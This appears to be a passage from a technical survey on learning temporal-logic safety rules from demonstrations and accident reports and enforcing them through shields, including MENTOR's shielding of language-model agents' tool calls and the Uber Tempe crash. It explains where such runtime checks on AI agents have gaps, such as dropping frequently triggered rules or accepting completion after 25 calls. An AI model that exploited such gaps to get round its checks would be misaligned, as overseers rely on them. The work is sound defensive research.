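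Forbidden examples remove this obstacle. Gold also showed that a learner can identify any rule that a finite automaton can check if the list contains every possible string, each marked as inside or outside the language. The learner goes through the automata in a fixed order and always guesses the first one that fits the examples seen so far.

The theorem does not rule out learning from allowed traces within a narrower class of rules. If formulas are limited to ten symbols, there are finitely many candidates, and a learner can succeed by always choosing one of the strictest rules that fit the traces. But this assumes that the demonstrator eventually shows every allowed run. After 40 real drives, the strictest rule that fits would forbid many harmless actions that the driver happened not to take.

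### Getting forbidden traces from a reward-seeking learner

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) obtains the missing examples of violations from a learner that pursues the reward. It extends the method of Kim and colleagues from forbidden states to temporal formulas. The method is a game between two players. One searches for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and the learner's runs violate, and the other trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under that formula.

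The formulas are in truncated LTL, a logic for finite traces whose basic statements compare one measured quantity with a threshold, such as "distance to red > 0.2". A robustness function ρ(ξ, φ) is positive if run ξ satisfies formula φ and negative if ξ violates φ, and its magnitude measures by how much.

A genetic algorithm searches for the formula. It starts with short formulas built from five operators, which are next, eventually, always, until and release. (In "p release q", q must hold up to and including the moment when p first holds, or for ever if p never does.) With κ measured quantities there are 6κ + 8κ² such formulas, or 860 for the ten quantities in the navigation tasks, although the researchers used only a selection. The algorithm also adds random variations on these formulas. It then repeatedly picks high-scoring formulas, swaps parts between them, and inserts, replaces or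 removes operators. For each candidate, a separate optimizer chooses the thresholds. The fitness score in round k is

F_k(φ) = (share of the learner's runs so far with ρ < 0) × (1 if every demonstration has ρ > 0, otherwise 0)

A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it or if it permits every run. A penalty that grows with the square of the formula's length favours short rules.

The policy player has to obey rules that depend on the past, so the software converts the formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to what the policy observes. The software spreads the penalty for each violation evenly over all the steps of the run because the step that caused it is unknown. After the last round, ILCL returns the formula whose policy chooses actions most like the demonstrator's.

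In the horn example, the game deals with the empty rule but not with the habit. Suppose the learner gains nothing by using the horn. In round 1 it drives through the closed barrier without sounding it, so the barrier rule and the horn rule both score 1. If the search happens to pick the horn rule, the learner sounds the horn in round 2 and drives through anyway. The barrier rule now does better, so in round 3 the learner waits for the barrier to open and enters silently. These are the scores after each round, before the penalty for length:

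| Rule | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier rule | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Horn rule | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything permitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search ends with both rules, even if the demonstrator sounded the horn only out of habit. By round 3 the learner may earn no more reward than the demonstrator, which would suggest that no rule is missing. The search does not take this into account, because its fitness score counts rejected runs and ignores reward.

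### What ILCL learned

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. For one learned formula per task, the last column shows the share of runs that obeyed the formula but broke the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Obeyed the learned rule, broke the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with hazards | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
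| Navigation in order | Visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press hard enough between two points, and don't touch the surface elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts far enough, and against the gripper until it is in | 100 | 11.2% |

For the first task, ILCL found

(G(red > 0.205) ∧ blue > 0.267) U (green < 0.081)

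where each colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour. The thresholds are close to the true values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. But the condition on red is now inside the "until", which demands nothing of its left side if the right side is true at once. A robot that starts at green may therefore drive through red, which the true rule forbids. Demonstrations that start elsewhere cannot reveal this difference.

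The comparison included five other methods. Three, including that of Kim and colleagues, learned constraints on single states or actions, and two imitated the demonstrator by dividing the task into stages. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every training environment, at most 32.5 per cent. The researchers then changed the surroundings and trained new policies under the learned rules. For example, they tilted the hole by 45 or 90 degrees, compared with at most 10 in the original training. All the other methods violated the true rule in more than 85 per cent of these runs, except for one imitation method that did better at wiping but often got stuck at the start.

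ILCL's violation rate for the peg in the new positions was 63.3 per cent. Most of the violations were small, but a run counted as a failure if it had even one. Cho and colleagues also blame the training method, which penalises violations but still allows them when the reward is high enough. A shield would block violations regardless of the reward, except those that the learned formula allows.

Cho and colleagues also used the learned peg rule on a real Franka robot arm, with the hole tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. They transferred only the rule from simulation, and the robot spent four hours learning a new policy under it for each angle. The robot inserted the peg at all three angles and kept it in stable contact with the hole. They present these as demonstrations and give no success rate.

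### Asking the demonstrator to explain

A recorded trace can fit several temporal rules, and a demonstrator could explain in one sentence which one is meant. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) combines allowed traces with such explanations. In its simplest example, the trace {p} {p} {p} fits G p (p always holds), F p (p holds at some point) and p ∧ X p ∧ XX p (p holds in the first three steps).

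The tool Janaka prompts GPT-4 with the traces and the explanation to generate five formulas. It scores each formula by how well it fits the traces. If none scores high enough, Janaka blanks out random parts of the best candidates and uses a constraint solver to fill the gaps to get the highest score.

In one example, users who log in (p) stay logged in (q) until their session expires (r) or they log out (s). The intended formula was G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), but GPT-4 began it with F instead of G. That version is true of any run with a single moment at which nobody logs in, so it forbids almost nothing. Janaka repaired it to

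G(p → G(q ∨ r ∨ s))

This restores the "always", but it also requires q, r or s to be true at every moment after the first login, a condition that is not in the explanation.

Gupta and colleagues tried 17 formulas and judged that 16 of the results expressed the intent well enough. Janaka improved on GPT-4's formula in 12 cases. GPT-4 produced almost no useful formulas without the explanations, and the solver found none in the time allowed without GPT-4's candidates.

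A better fit to the traces did not always mean a better rule. For a home alarm system, the repair raised the fitness score from 1.72 to 4.97 but lowered the researchers' own rating of the formula from 3.75 to 2.50 out of 5. The researchers also generated the traces from the correct formulas and wrote the explanations to match, so they did not test how well the method handles incomplete or wrong explanations.

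### Restricting the form of the rule

ATLAS also lets users set conditions on the formula's structure, such as "starts with G", "mentions region R" or "contains no other temporal operator". Users can add goals, such as making the formula as short as possible or using certain propositions as often as possible. The solver then looks for the formula that best meets these goals among those that satisfy the conditions and separate the traces.

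One test involved two processes that must never be in a critical section at the same time. Every recorded run began with process 0 at its first instruction, so Flie could return a formula that described only this starting point. More recordings would not have helped, because every run started this way. Zhang and colleagues asked ATLAS for a formula of the form G φ, where φ had no temporal operators and used the critical-section propositions, cs₀ and cs₁, as much as possible. ATLAS found the correct rule, G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), but the user had to know in advance that the critical sections mattered.

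ATLAS can also loosen a rule that is too strict. A radiation therapy machine had the rule G(xray → spreader), which requires a metal spreader to be in place throughout X-ray mode. The rule blocked harmless changes of mode while the beam was off. ATLAS used examples of acceptable and dangerous runs to revise it, and was limited to adding conditions or exceptions. It found G((xray ∧ fired) → spreader), which requires the spreader only when the beam is fired in X-ray mode.

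ATLAS found an expected formula within three minutes for 113 of 138 problems with such restrictions, while Flie found one for 35. Flie cannot use the restrictions, so it had to list formulas until it found a suitable one. Zhang and colleagues built the problems around restrictions that ATLAS can express, and chose them knowing the answers.

One useful restriction for a shield is to allow only safety formulas. In the cart example, banning "horn" from the formula would also remove the horn rule, but somebody would again have to know that the horn is irrelevant.

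### Keeping a fixed safety rule while learning the task

When a safety rule is already written, software can learn the rest of the task from demonstrations without weakening the rule. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues do this with automata in *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*. Like dynamic shielding, their method merges states in a tree of recorded runs. The resulting automaton describes the task and how often the demonstrator chose each way of doing it.

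Merging states too freely can lose a safety rule. In one example, a robot in a grid has to reach a charging station but must not charge while wet, so if it enters water, it has to dry on a carpet first. With cautious merging, the method learned this correctly from five demonstrations, but it also learned an accidental rule that the robot must charge one step after leaving the carpet. More aggressive merging shrank the automaton to two states and allowed the robot to charge while wet.

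To prevent this, Watanabe and colleagues convert the written safety rule into an automaton and run every demonstration through it. Each state in the tree then carries a label that gives the state of the safety automaton at that point, such as "wet" or "dry". The software may merge two states only if their labels match. Every step of the learned automaton therefore corresponds to a permitted step of the safety automaton, and so

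L(learned) ⊆ L(safe)

The proof requires that no demonstration breaks the safety rule. A simpler method is to learn without the rule and then remove all unsafe runs from the result. This is just as safe, but in the example it produced an automaton with 13 states instead of five and about 22 times the error in the demonstrator's preferences.

The robot plans with the learned automaton by choosing the most probable run it can carry out in its surroundings. A shield could use the safety automaton, but a person had to write the rule behind it before learning began.

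### Learning from states that an expert has labelled

In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022) learn rules about risk. An expert labels single states as safe or dangerous, given a number of steps k and a probability α, and so has to judge what is likely to happen within k steps. The software then searches for a formula that every safe state satisfies and no dangerous state does. The formulas can refer to kinds of object, so one rule can cover any number of trucks or containers.

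In their example, containers of lithium and containers of water-based liquids must be in different trucks within 20 steps, with 80 per cent certainty. The formula printed for this rule is

P≥0.8 G≤20 [lithium(X) ∧ waterBased(Z) ∧ in(X, T1) ∧ in(Z, T2)]

The formula requires the separation to last throughout the 20 steps, while the English sentence requires it only by the end of them. Under the definitions in the same work, the formula is also true if just one pair of containers is in different trucks, so a second lithium container could be next to the water.

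If the expert doesn't know how the agent behaves, a state counts as safe when the agent could stay safe by acting in some way. If the expert has a particular agent in mind, the learned rule applies only to that agent. Rens and colleagues propose using the learned formulas as safety specifications and test the method on an artificial domain.

### Learned rules that block actions

LogicGuard, by Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, enforces learned rules while an agent runs. It divides the work between people and software: experts write the safety rules, and a language model learns rules that make the agent more efficient. This second model, the critic, reads complete runs of the agent and proposes rules of the form G(situation → X action) or G(situation → X ¬action). In the game Minecraft, for example,

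G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

stops the agent from making a tool it already has. An automaton checks each action that the agent proposes. If the action breaks a rule, the agent has to choose another.

In the experiments, the critic wrote all of LogicGuard's rules. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and o3-mini as the critic, the share of completed household tasks rose from 47 to 72 per cent. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so second attempts may explain part of the gain. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 per cent, and the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, over five runs with each method.

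Gokhale and colleagues' LogicGuard drops any rule that blocks the agent more than a set number of times. This makes sense for rules meant to improve efficiency, because one that keeps blocking the agent is probably wrong. Dropping a safety rule this way would be dangerous, because a cart that kept trying to drive onto the crossing would eventually be allowed to. LogicGuard also checks each action without solving a safety game, so it can approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

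### From a learned rule to a shield

LogicGuard is the only one of these systems that blocks actions at run time. None of the experiments described here used a learned rule to compute a shield from a safety game:

| Method | What it learns | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | formula | returned it to an engineer |
| Janaka | formula | compared it with the intended formula |
| ILCL | formula | trained a policy under it |
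| Watanabe and colleagues | automaton | planned the robot's route |
| Rens and colleagues | probabilistic formula | proposed it as a safety specification |
| LogicGuard | formulas | blocked single actions, without a safety game |

ILCL's first navigation rule requires the robot to reach green eventually, so it is not a safety specification. To build a shield from it, an engineer would have to replace the "until" with its weak version or add a deadline, and supply a model of how the robot moves. The shield would then enforce the rule exactly, so it would still let a robot that starts at green drive through red. To learn a rule that forbids this, the search needs a forbidden trace in which it happens, from either a simulation or an accident report.

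## Turning accident reports into rules

An accident report describes a run that ended in harm, which is what a set of safe demonstrations lacks. Getting from the report to a rule that a shield can enforce takes six steps:

1. Extract the events and their order.
2. Reconstruct the run, with times, positions and speeds.
3. Identify what would have prevented the harm.
4. Generalize this to a rule for similar situations.
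5. Express the rule in propositions that the system can observe.
6. Add the rule to the shield.

Researchers have automated parts of the first four steps, mostly for road crashes.

### From a police narrative to a sequence of events

After a crash, US police fill in coded fields and write a short narrative. The fields leave out much of what a rule needs. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash coded as an angle crash at a junction with traffic lights, in daylight. According to the narrative and diagram, a car turned left on a flashing yellow arrow without giving way to an oncoming car going straight ahead on green. These details make it possible to write a rule about left turns on a flashing arrow, whereas "angle crash" is too broad a category for a useful rule.

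Uddin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to extract details from the reports on 312 Florida crashes that caused death or incapacitating injury. The details included the signal, each vehicle's movement and direction, and the driver's fault. People reviewed the output and found that the police had put many crashes in the wrong category or under "Other".

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, worked on the reconstruction step. Many cars contain an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from the last seconds before a collision. A crash with several collisions may produce several records, and somebody has to work out which belongs to the first collision. In their system, one language model combines the narrative and the scene diagram into an account of the crash. Another compares this account with the recorder data, decides which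 vehicle hit which, and picks the relevant record for each vehicle.

The system was right in all 4,155 trials on 277 rear-end crashes. Research analysts without special training in reconstruction were right on 36 of the 39 hardest crashes. But all the crashes were of one type, in which the car in front had slowed down, and the system only had to identify roles and records. It did not work out where each car was at each moment, which a trace requires. The recorder also covers only the last five to ten seconds, so it often misses how the danger began.

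### From causes to countermeasures

In *Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety* (2025), Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and colleagues trained the small language model Llama 3 8B on findings from 226 studies of freeway crashes. They then gave it the recorded details of individual crashes and asked for the main cause of each. The most prominent answers were drunk driving, speeding, aggressive driving and inattention. In a questionnaire, traffic safety researchers agreed with its answers 88.89 per cent of the time.

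That figure shows that experts found the answers plausible. It doesn't show whether the answers were correct, because nobody had independently established the true causes. The model's input also included fields in which the police had recorded speeding, aggressive driving and alcohol, so some of its answers may only repeat the officer's opinion.

Knowing the cause of an accident is not enough to write a rule, because a cause such as "inattention" leaves open what a machine should have done. Uddin and colleagues also recommended countermeasures. At one junction, five drivers had turned left on a flashing yellow arrow into the path of oncoming cars. The countermeasure was to let drivers turn left only while oncoming traffic has a red light. Published estimates suggest that this reduces left-turn crashes by about 76 per cent.

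This countermeasure happens to be a safety specification for the traffic lights:

G ¬(left_turn_allowed ∧ oncoming_allowed)

One recommendation from Uddin and colleagues has the same form as the rule that a highway and a farm road never both have a green light. But they wrote their recommendations for road engineers, and some of them, such as cameras that catch drivers who run red lights, do not restrict what a controller may do.

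Their system recommends measures for a new junction by retrieving similar junctions and asking a language model to choose. It suggested 3.91 measures per junction on average, of which 3.14 were on the reference list. Precision was 0.82 and recall, the share of the listed measures it found, was 0.85. The researchers compiled the reference list from the same kind of crash reports, with help from GPT-5.5, so the scores measure agreement with their judgement, not how many crashes the measures would prevent.

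### Robot rules in plain English

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated lists of general rules, called constitutions, for robots. They also built a set of test questions, partly from the records of about 100 US hospital emergency departments.

The researchers drew on hospital records of 338,265 injuries from 2023. These records are very short. In one, the only information is that a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore had to generate most of each scenario, along with safe and unsafe actions. In one scenario, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway and can either put up "wet floor" signs or leave without them.

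The researchers used these records to produce test questions, but they generated the robot constitutions from images. They took photographs of homes and offices, had an image model add hazards such as a small child beside the robot, and asked Gemini for rules that would prevent harm. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. To refine a rule, a language model generates a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats the process.

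The rules from images also helped with questions about injuries. Gemini agreed with human raters 94.67 per cent of the time with one short constitution, 89.74 per cent without a constitution, and 87.60 per cent with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The injury test had only 163 human labels, so a difference of five points depends on few answers.

Unlike a shield, the software applies the rules by putting the constitution at the start of a prompt and asking the model whether an instruction violates it. The model has to interpret the English each time, and in a live demonstration it judged that cutting a banana would violate a rule protecting fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before the robot acts, but they tested only the checking, not the complete system. They also warn against using the constitutions where a robot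 needs safety guarantees. The method doesn't compute a safe region, so the model may approve an action that makes later harm unavoidable.

None of these four systems goes all the way from an accident report to a temporal rule that a shield enforces. People still have to do the remaining steps by hand, and a well-documented crash shows what those steps involve.

### What the car in Tempe recorded

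On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's log. The table below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

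| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Where the software expected her to go | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction | 110 m |
| 5.2 | other | nowhere | 100 m |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere | 80 m |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | vehicle, then switching between vehicle and other | along the next lane, or nowhere | 75 to 50 m |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere | 50 m |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | 48 m |
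| 1.5 | other | nowhere, but partly in the car's path | 28 m |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | 22 m |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It predicted an object's movement from the object's label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also treated every object labelled "other" as stationary.

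The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. By then, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually in such cases, leaving emergency braking to the human operator. The operator had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

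The software's braking limits determined when it could no longer avoid the crash. It could slow the car by at most 7 m/s² and increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) covers nearly 26 metres in that time and is still moving at about 15 m/s. It then needs another 15² / (2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop, for a total of about 42 metres.

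About 2.2 seconds before the crash, the car was 42 metres from the impact point and could no longer stop in time within the software's braking limits. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The brakes could slow the car faster than those limits allowed. Police calculated an average deceleration of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², which would have stopped the car in about 22 metres.

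### Three rules for one crash

Each of these candidate rules forbids everything that the one before it forbids, and more:

- Pedestrian rule: G((pedestrian ∧ in_path) → X braking)
- Path rule: G(in_path → X braking)
- Caution rule: G((in_path ∨ unsettled) → X braking)

"Pedestrian" is the software's own label. "In_path" is true if an object's predicted path overlaps the car's path, even partly. "Unsettled" is true if, in the last two seconds, the software has changed its label for an object on the road ahead. "Braking" means slowing enough to stop before reaching the object, or slowing as hard as possible if it is too late to stop in time.

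| | Pedestrian rule | Path rule | Caution rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the recorded labels trigger it | never | 1.5 seconds before impact | 4.2 seconds before impact |
| Result within the software's braking limits | impact at 39 mph | impact at about 30 mph | car can stop |
| Result with full braking | impact at 39 mph | car can stop | car can stop |
| What else it blocks | little | passing a van parked partly in the lane | driving normally past anything with an unstable label |

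The car would have complied with the pedestrian rule, the obvious lesson from the crash, and still hit the woman, because its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The rule might well have worked if the software had labeled her correctly and consistently. The software didn't assign a destination to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could predict from their observed speed that they would cross.

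The path rule works without recognizing a person, but it relies on the software's predictions, which placed her in the car's path very late. Whether it would have prevented the crash depends on how hard the shield may brake. Full braking from 1.5 seconds before impact would have stopped the car with several metres to spare. If "in_path" required a complete overlap, the rule would have taken effect only at 1.2 seconds, when full braking would barely have been enough. The rule also makes the car stop when it could safely steer round an obstacle, such as a parked van.

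The caution rule would have taken effect with about 80 metres left. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of what the software allowed. The drawback is that the car would also brake for every plastic bag or parked trailer that the software can't label consistently. The NTSB's timeline covers only the crash, so it doesn't show how often labels changed on ordinary drives. Engineers could find out how often the rule would cause unnecessary braking by replaying it on recorded drives. The car was on its second lap of the test route, so its logs probably include a harmless trip along the same road earlier that evening.

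A replay can show when a rule would first have taken effect, but not everything that would have happened next. If the car had braked, its sensors would have detected the woman from different distances, and the car might have labeled her differently. She might also have reacted differently.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes. Uber estimated that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, and it reported this to the NTSB (Fortune, 2019). The change shows that developers can also respond to an accident by correcting the shield's environment model. A model that treats an unidentified object as stationary is faulty because it leaves out the possibility that the object is moving. Adding the caution rule would compensate for this fault by slowing the car in many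 situations where a better model would let it drive on.

### What a single report leaves open

An accident report provides one forbidden trace and few comparable safe ones. Given the Tempe run and some uneventful daytime drives, a program that learns from labelled traces could produce the rule "never drive in the dark". The crash also involved a bicycle, a place without a crosswalk, a distracted operator and an object classification that kept changing. To find out which of these factors matter, engineers need runs that differ in only one of them, such as a night drive on which the classification kept changing and nothing happened. The paired safe and unsafe actions in the DeepMind work are comparisons of this kind, but they are fictional examples generated by a language model.

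Investigators also have to judge which causes matter most. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona as contributing factors. An engineer who starts from the probable cause might write a rule that the car must slow down if the operator looks away from the road for two seconds. The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash, so this rule would have taken effect with more than 70 metres left, whatever label the software gave the pedestrian. The rule would need software that tracks the operator's gaze in real time. The car already had a camera facing her, but Uber rarely reviewed such video after drives and added real-time monitoring only after the crash.

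Someone who starts from the pedestrian's behaviour would change the road instead. The city did this by replacing a decorative brick path in the median, which had looked like a footpath, with rocks. The NTSB also criticized Uber for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it. That system did much the same job as a shield, and adding a rule doesn't help if the component that enforces it is switched off.

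Near misses rarely reach the records. The crash history for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians in ten years, although a later one-day count found 66 people on foot there, perhaps more than usual because of a concert nearby. The crash history would look the same if drivers had often braked just in time. The hospital data include only people who went to an emergency department, and the Florida study included only fatal and incapacitating crashes. Even the records of serious crashes are incomplete. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that reports in some US states omit alcohol in 30 to 50 per cent of fatal or serious crashes.

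Blame can influence what people write down. Only drivers who survive a crash can give the police their version of it. If the officer assigns fault to one driver, a program that extracts "driver fault" treats that opinion as data. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it depends on companies for evidence. Uber supplied the data from the car, and the working group listed in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* consisted of an NTSB investigator, a manager from Uber and a director from Volvo, which built the car. Investigators need the companies' help to understand private software, but the companies have an interest in the result.

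### Why a new rule means a new calculation

Suppose a cart stopped just before the barrier crossing and another cart ran into it from behind. The accident report leads to a new rule, G ¬(near ∧ stopped), where "near" means one or two cells from the crossing. The existing shield already keeps the cart off the crossing while the barrier is closed. It may not be enough to compute a second shield for the new rule and allow only the actions that both shields permit.

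The table shows the speeds at which the cart is safe at each distance, with the barrier always closed:

| Cells to the crossing | Old rule alone | New rule alone | Overlap | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | none |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 4 or more | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

A cart one cell away at speed 1 can obey the old rule by stopping or the new rule by driving on. It is therefore in the safe region of each rule, but no action satisfies both.

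The software has to remove this state from the overlap and then look for other states that depended on it. The next pass removes both remaining states at two cells from the crossing, because every move from them breaks a rule or leads to the state just removed. Another pass removes the state with speed 2 at three cells, and then the calculation ends. The cart now has to stop at least three cells from the crossing. A cart at three cells and speed 1 may no longer continue at that speed, although each rule alone would permit this.

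*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proves that this procedure is correct for rules that require a system to stay within a given set of states. Any controller that obeys both rules and never gets stuck uses only actions that both separate shields allow, so the software can start from those actions instead of solving the whole game again. Some rules need more work first, such as the caution rule for the Tempe car. That rule refers to the last two seconds, so its automaton needs extra states to remember recent label changes, and the software has to build a larger product before it can compare safe regions.

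A new rule can also leave no safe states, even if the new rule and the existing one are each realizable separately. Engineers therefore have to repeat the realizability check each time they add a rule.

### Rules that change during operation

Corsi and colleagues developed their method for robots whose rules change as they move. Their example is a robot that senses only a small square around itself and discovers obstacles on the way. Each new obstacle adds a rule against entering its location. The method changes the specification and keeps the environment model fixed, whereas dynamic shielding, as Waga and colleagues use the term, updates the model.

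The specification is parametric, meaning that engineers list the possible basic rules in advance and any combination of them may apply at a given moment. With the coarsest grid, the robot's surroundings have 400 cells, each of which may contain an obstacle. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to prepare a shield for each, so the software computes one shield per cell beforehand. During operation, it combines the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and removes the states in which the robot would get stuck.

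In simulation, the preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. The researchers tried 70 random navigation tasks with each grid. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. This may still be too slow for a real robot, since the simulated one chose an action every 0.1 seconds. The shielded robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck.

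Switching shields is risky if the robot is outside the new shield's safe region. Corsi and colleagues solve this by treating everything beyond the robot's view as forbidden. If the new shield has no safe action for the current state, the robot keeps using the old one until it reaches a state that the new shield covers. This is safe because the old shield kept the robot away from any place where an unseen obstacle could be. The proof assumes that the obstacles don't move.

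A rule from an accident report may not be on the prepared list, especially if it needs a new proposition such as "unsettled". In that case engineers have to extend the model and compute a new shield. They also can't rely on the old shield during the changeover. If the rule against stopping near the crossing takes effect while a cart is two cells away at speed 1, the old shield may let it stop there, which the new rule forbids. The engineers should install the update while the cart is standing at least three cells from the crossing.

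## Systems that go from a document to an enforced rule

Many companies now use language models as agents, which means the models can use software tools to do tasks such as booking a trip or ordering a laptop by themselves. The rules an agent should follow are often already in a manual for employees. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that turns such a manual into a shield. Language models write the specification, and ordinary software computes the shield and uses it to check the agent's actions. The system automates more of the process than the others in this section.

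### Order and details

MENTOR formalizes two kinds of rules from a manual separately. Some concern the order of actions, such as "check the distance before any booking", and others concern the details of one action, such as who may fly business class.

Rules about order become LTL formulas over finite traces, in which each tool call is one step. MENTOR adds an operator for the past: O p is true if p holds now or held at an earlier step. The distance rule is then

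G(book → O check)

A manual also contains duties, which the agent has to fulfil before it finishes. The duty to book a flight has the form F booked_ok, where booked_ok has to mean a successful booking, because otherwise a failed attempt would fulfil the duty. If the manual lets someone waive the duty, the formula has to be F(booked_ok ∨ waived). A shield that only blocks violations could not enforce such a duty on an endless run. But an agent's task ends when it calls a tool named "done", so MENTOR can block that call while any duty is open.

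Rules about details become constraints on a call's arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as the travel class. These constraints are handled by an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. A constraint can refer to earlier results, for example by requiring that a reservation number came from a previous lookup. Keeping such values out of the LTL formulas keeps the game small, because the game doesn't need a separate proposition for every price or reservation number.

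In the main experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote the specifications in a loop with three roles. A translator drafts the formulas and constraints, an evaluator checks the draft using test traces, and an orchestrator coordinates the work. Each rule keeps a link to the sentence in the manual it came from. Anand and colleagues state that the loop does not guarantee a correct specification, especially when a rule is ambiguous.

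The software builds a game from the formulas about order, in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. Solving the game produces a strategy template, which marks some calls at each position as unsafe and others as progressing, meaning they bring an open duty closer to completion. The agent can choose any safe call, whereas an ordinary strategy would name one next call for each position.

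### A business trip from Toronto to Chicago

In the main example, an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual requires a distance check before any booking. It allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

1. A second language model, the labeller, turns the request into structured data: the two cities, "business" as the class and "false" for urgency. This opens a duty to book travel on the route.
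2. The agent tries to book a train. The template marks all bookings as unsafe at this point, so the shield does not execute the call. It quotes the distance rule and suggests a distance check for the same two cities.
3. The agent checks the distance, and the tool answers in free text. The labeller picks one label from a short list, here "500 km or more". In the new position, booking a flight is a progressing call.
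4. If the agent asks for a business-class seat, the solver checks the condition "class ≠ business ∨ B", where B is true only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. B is false, so the shield blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.
5. Until a booking succeeds, the shield refuses the call "done" and reminds the agent of the open duty.

The labeller serves as the labelling function. If the economy seats had sold out and the labeller wrongly marked the request as urgent, the shield would allow business class even with correct formulas.

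MENTOR's last step does not strictly enforce duties. In one set of tests, the shield accepted "done" after 25 tool calls whether or not the agent had fulfilled its duties. This cutoff keeps a stuck agent from running indefinitely.

### Advice in words or changed probabilities

The prompt shield delivers its decisions as text, as in the example. It works with any agent, but the agent has to follow the advice. In one test, the small model Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and was supposed to check the food inventory before giving the patient anything. When it tried to give the patient milk, the shield blocked the call and suggested the inventory check. Llama made other calls, repeated the blocked one, and never treated the patient.

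The token shield steps in earlier, while the model is still writing the name of a tool. As in GraFT's grammar, it sets the probability of some tokens to zero. It also raises the probability of tokens that lead to a progressing call. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new value before rescaling is

- 0, if every tool name that v could lead to is unsafe
- p(v) + ηb, if v continues a progressing call
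- p(v) otherwise

The strength η was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 and rises at each step where the agent does not make the progressing call. Suppose that at the start of the Toronto task the model gives "book" a probability of 0.7, "check" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. The shield removes "book" and raises "check" to 0.7. After rescaling, "check" has a probability of 0.7 / 0.8, about 88 per cent. If the agent does something else and faces the same choice again, b is 2 and the figure rises to about 92 per cent. With this shield, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

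MENTOR still evaluates the finished call, because the token shield restricts each argument separately and two values that are each allowed can form a forbidden combination. The token shield also requires access to the model's probabilities, and engineers must adapt it to each model's tool-call format.

### How often all five runs succeed

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that completes a task 80 per cent of the time has only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

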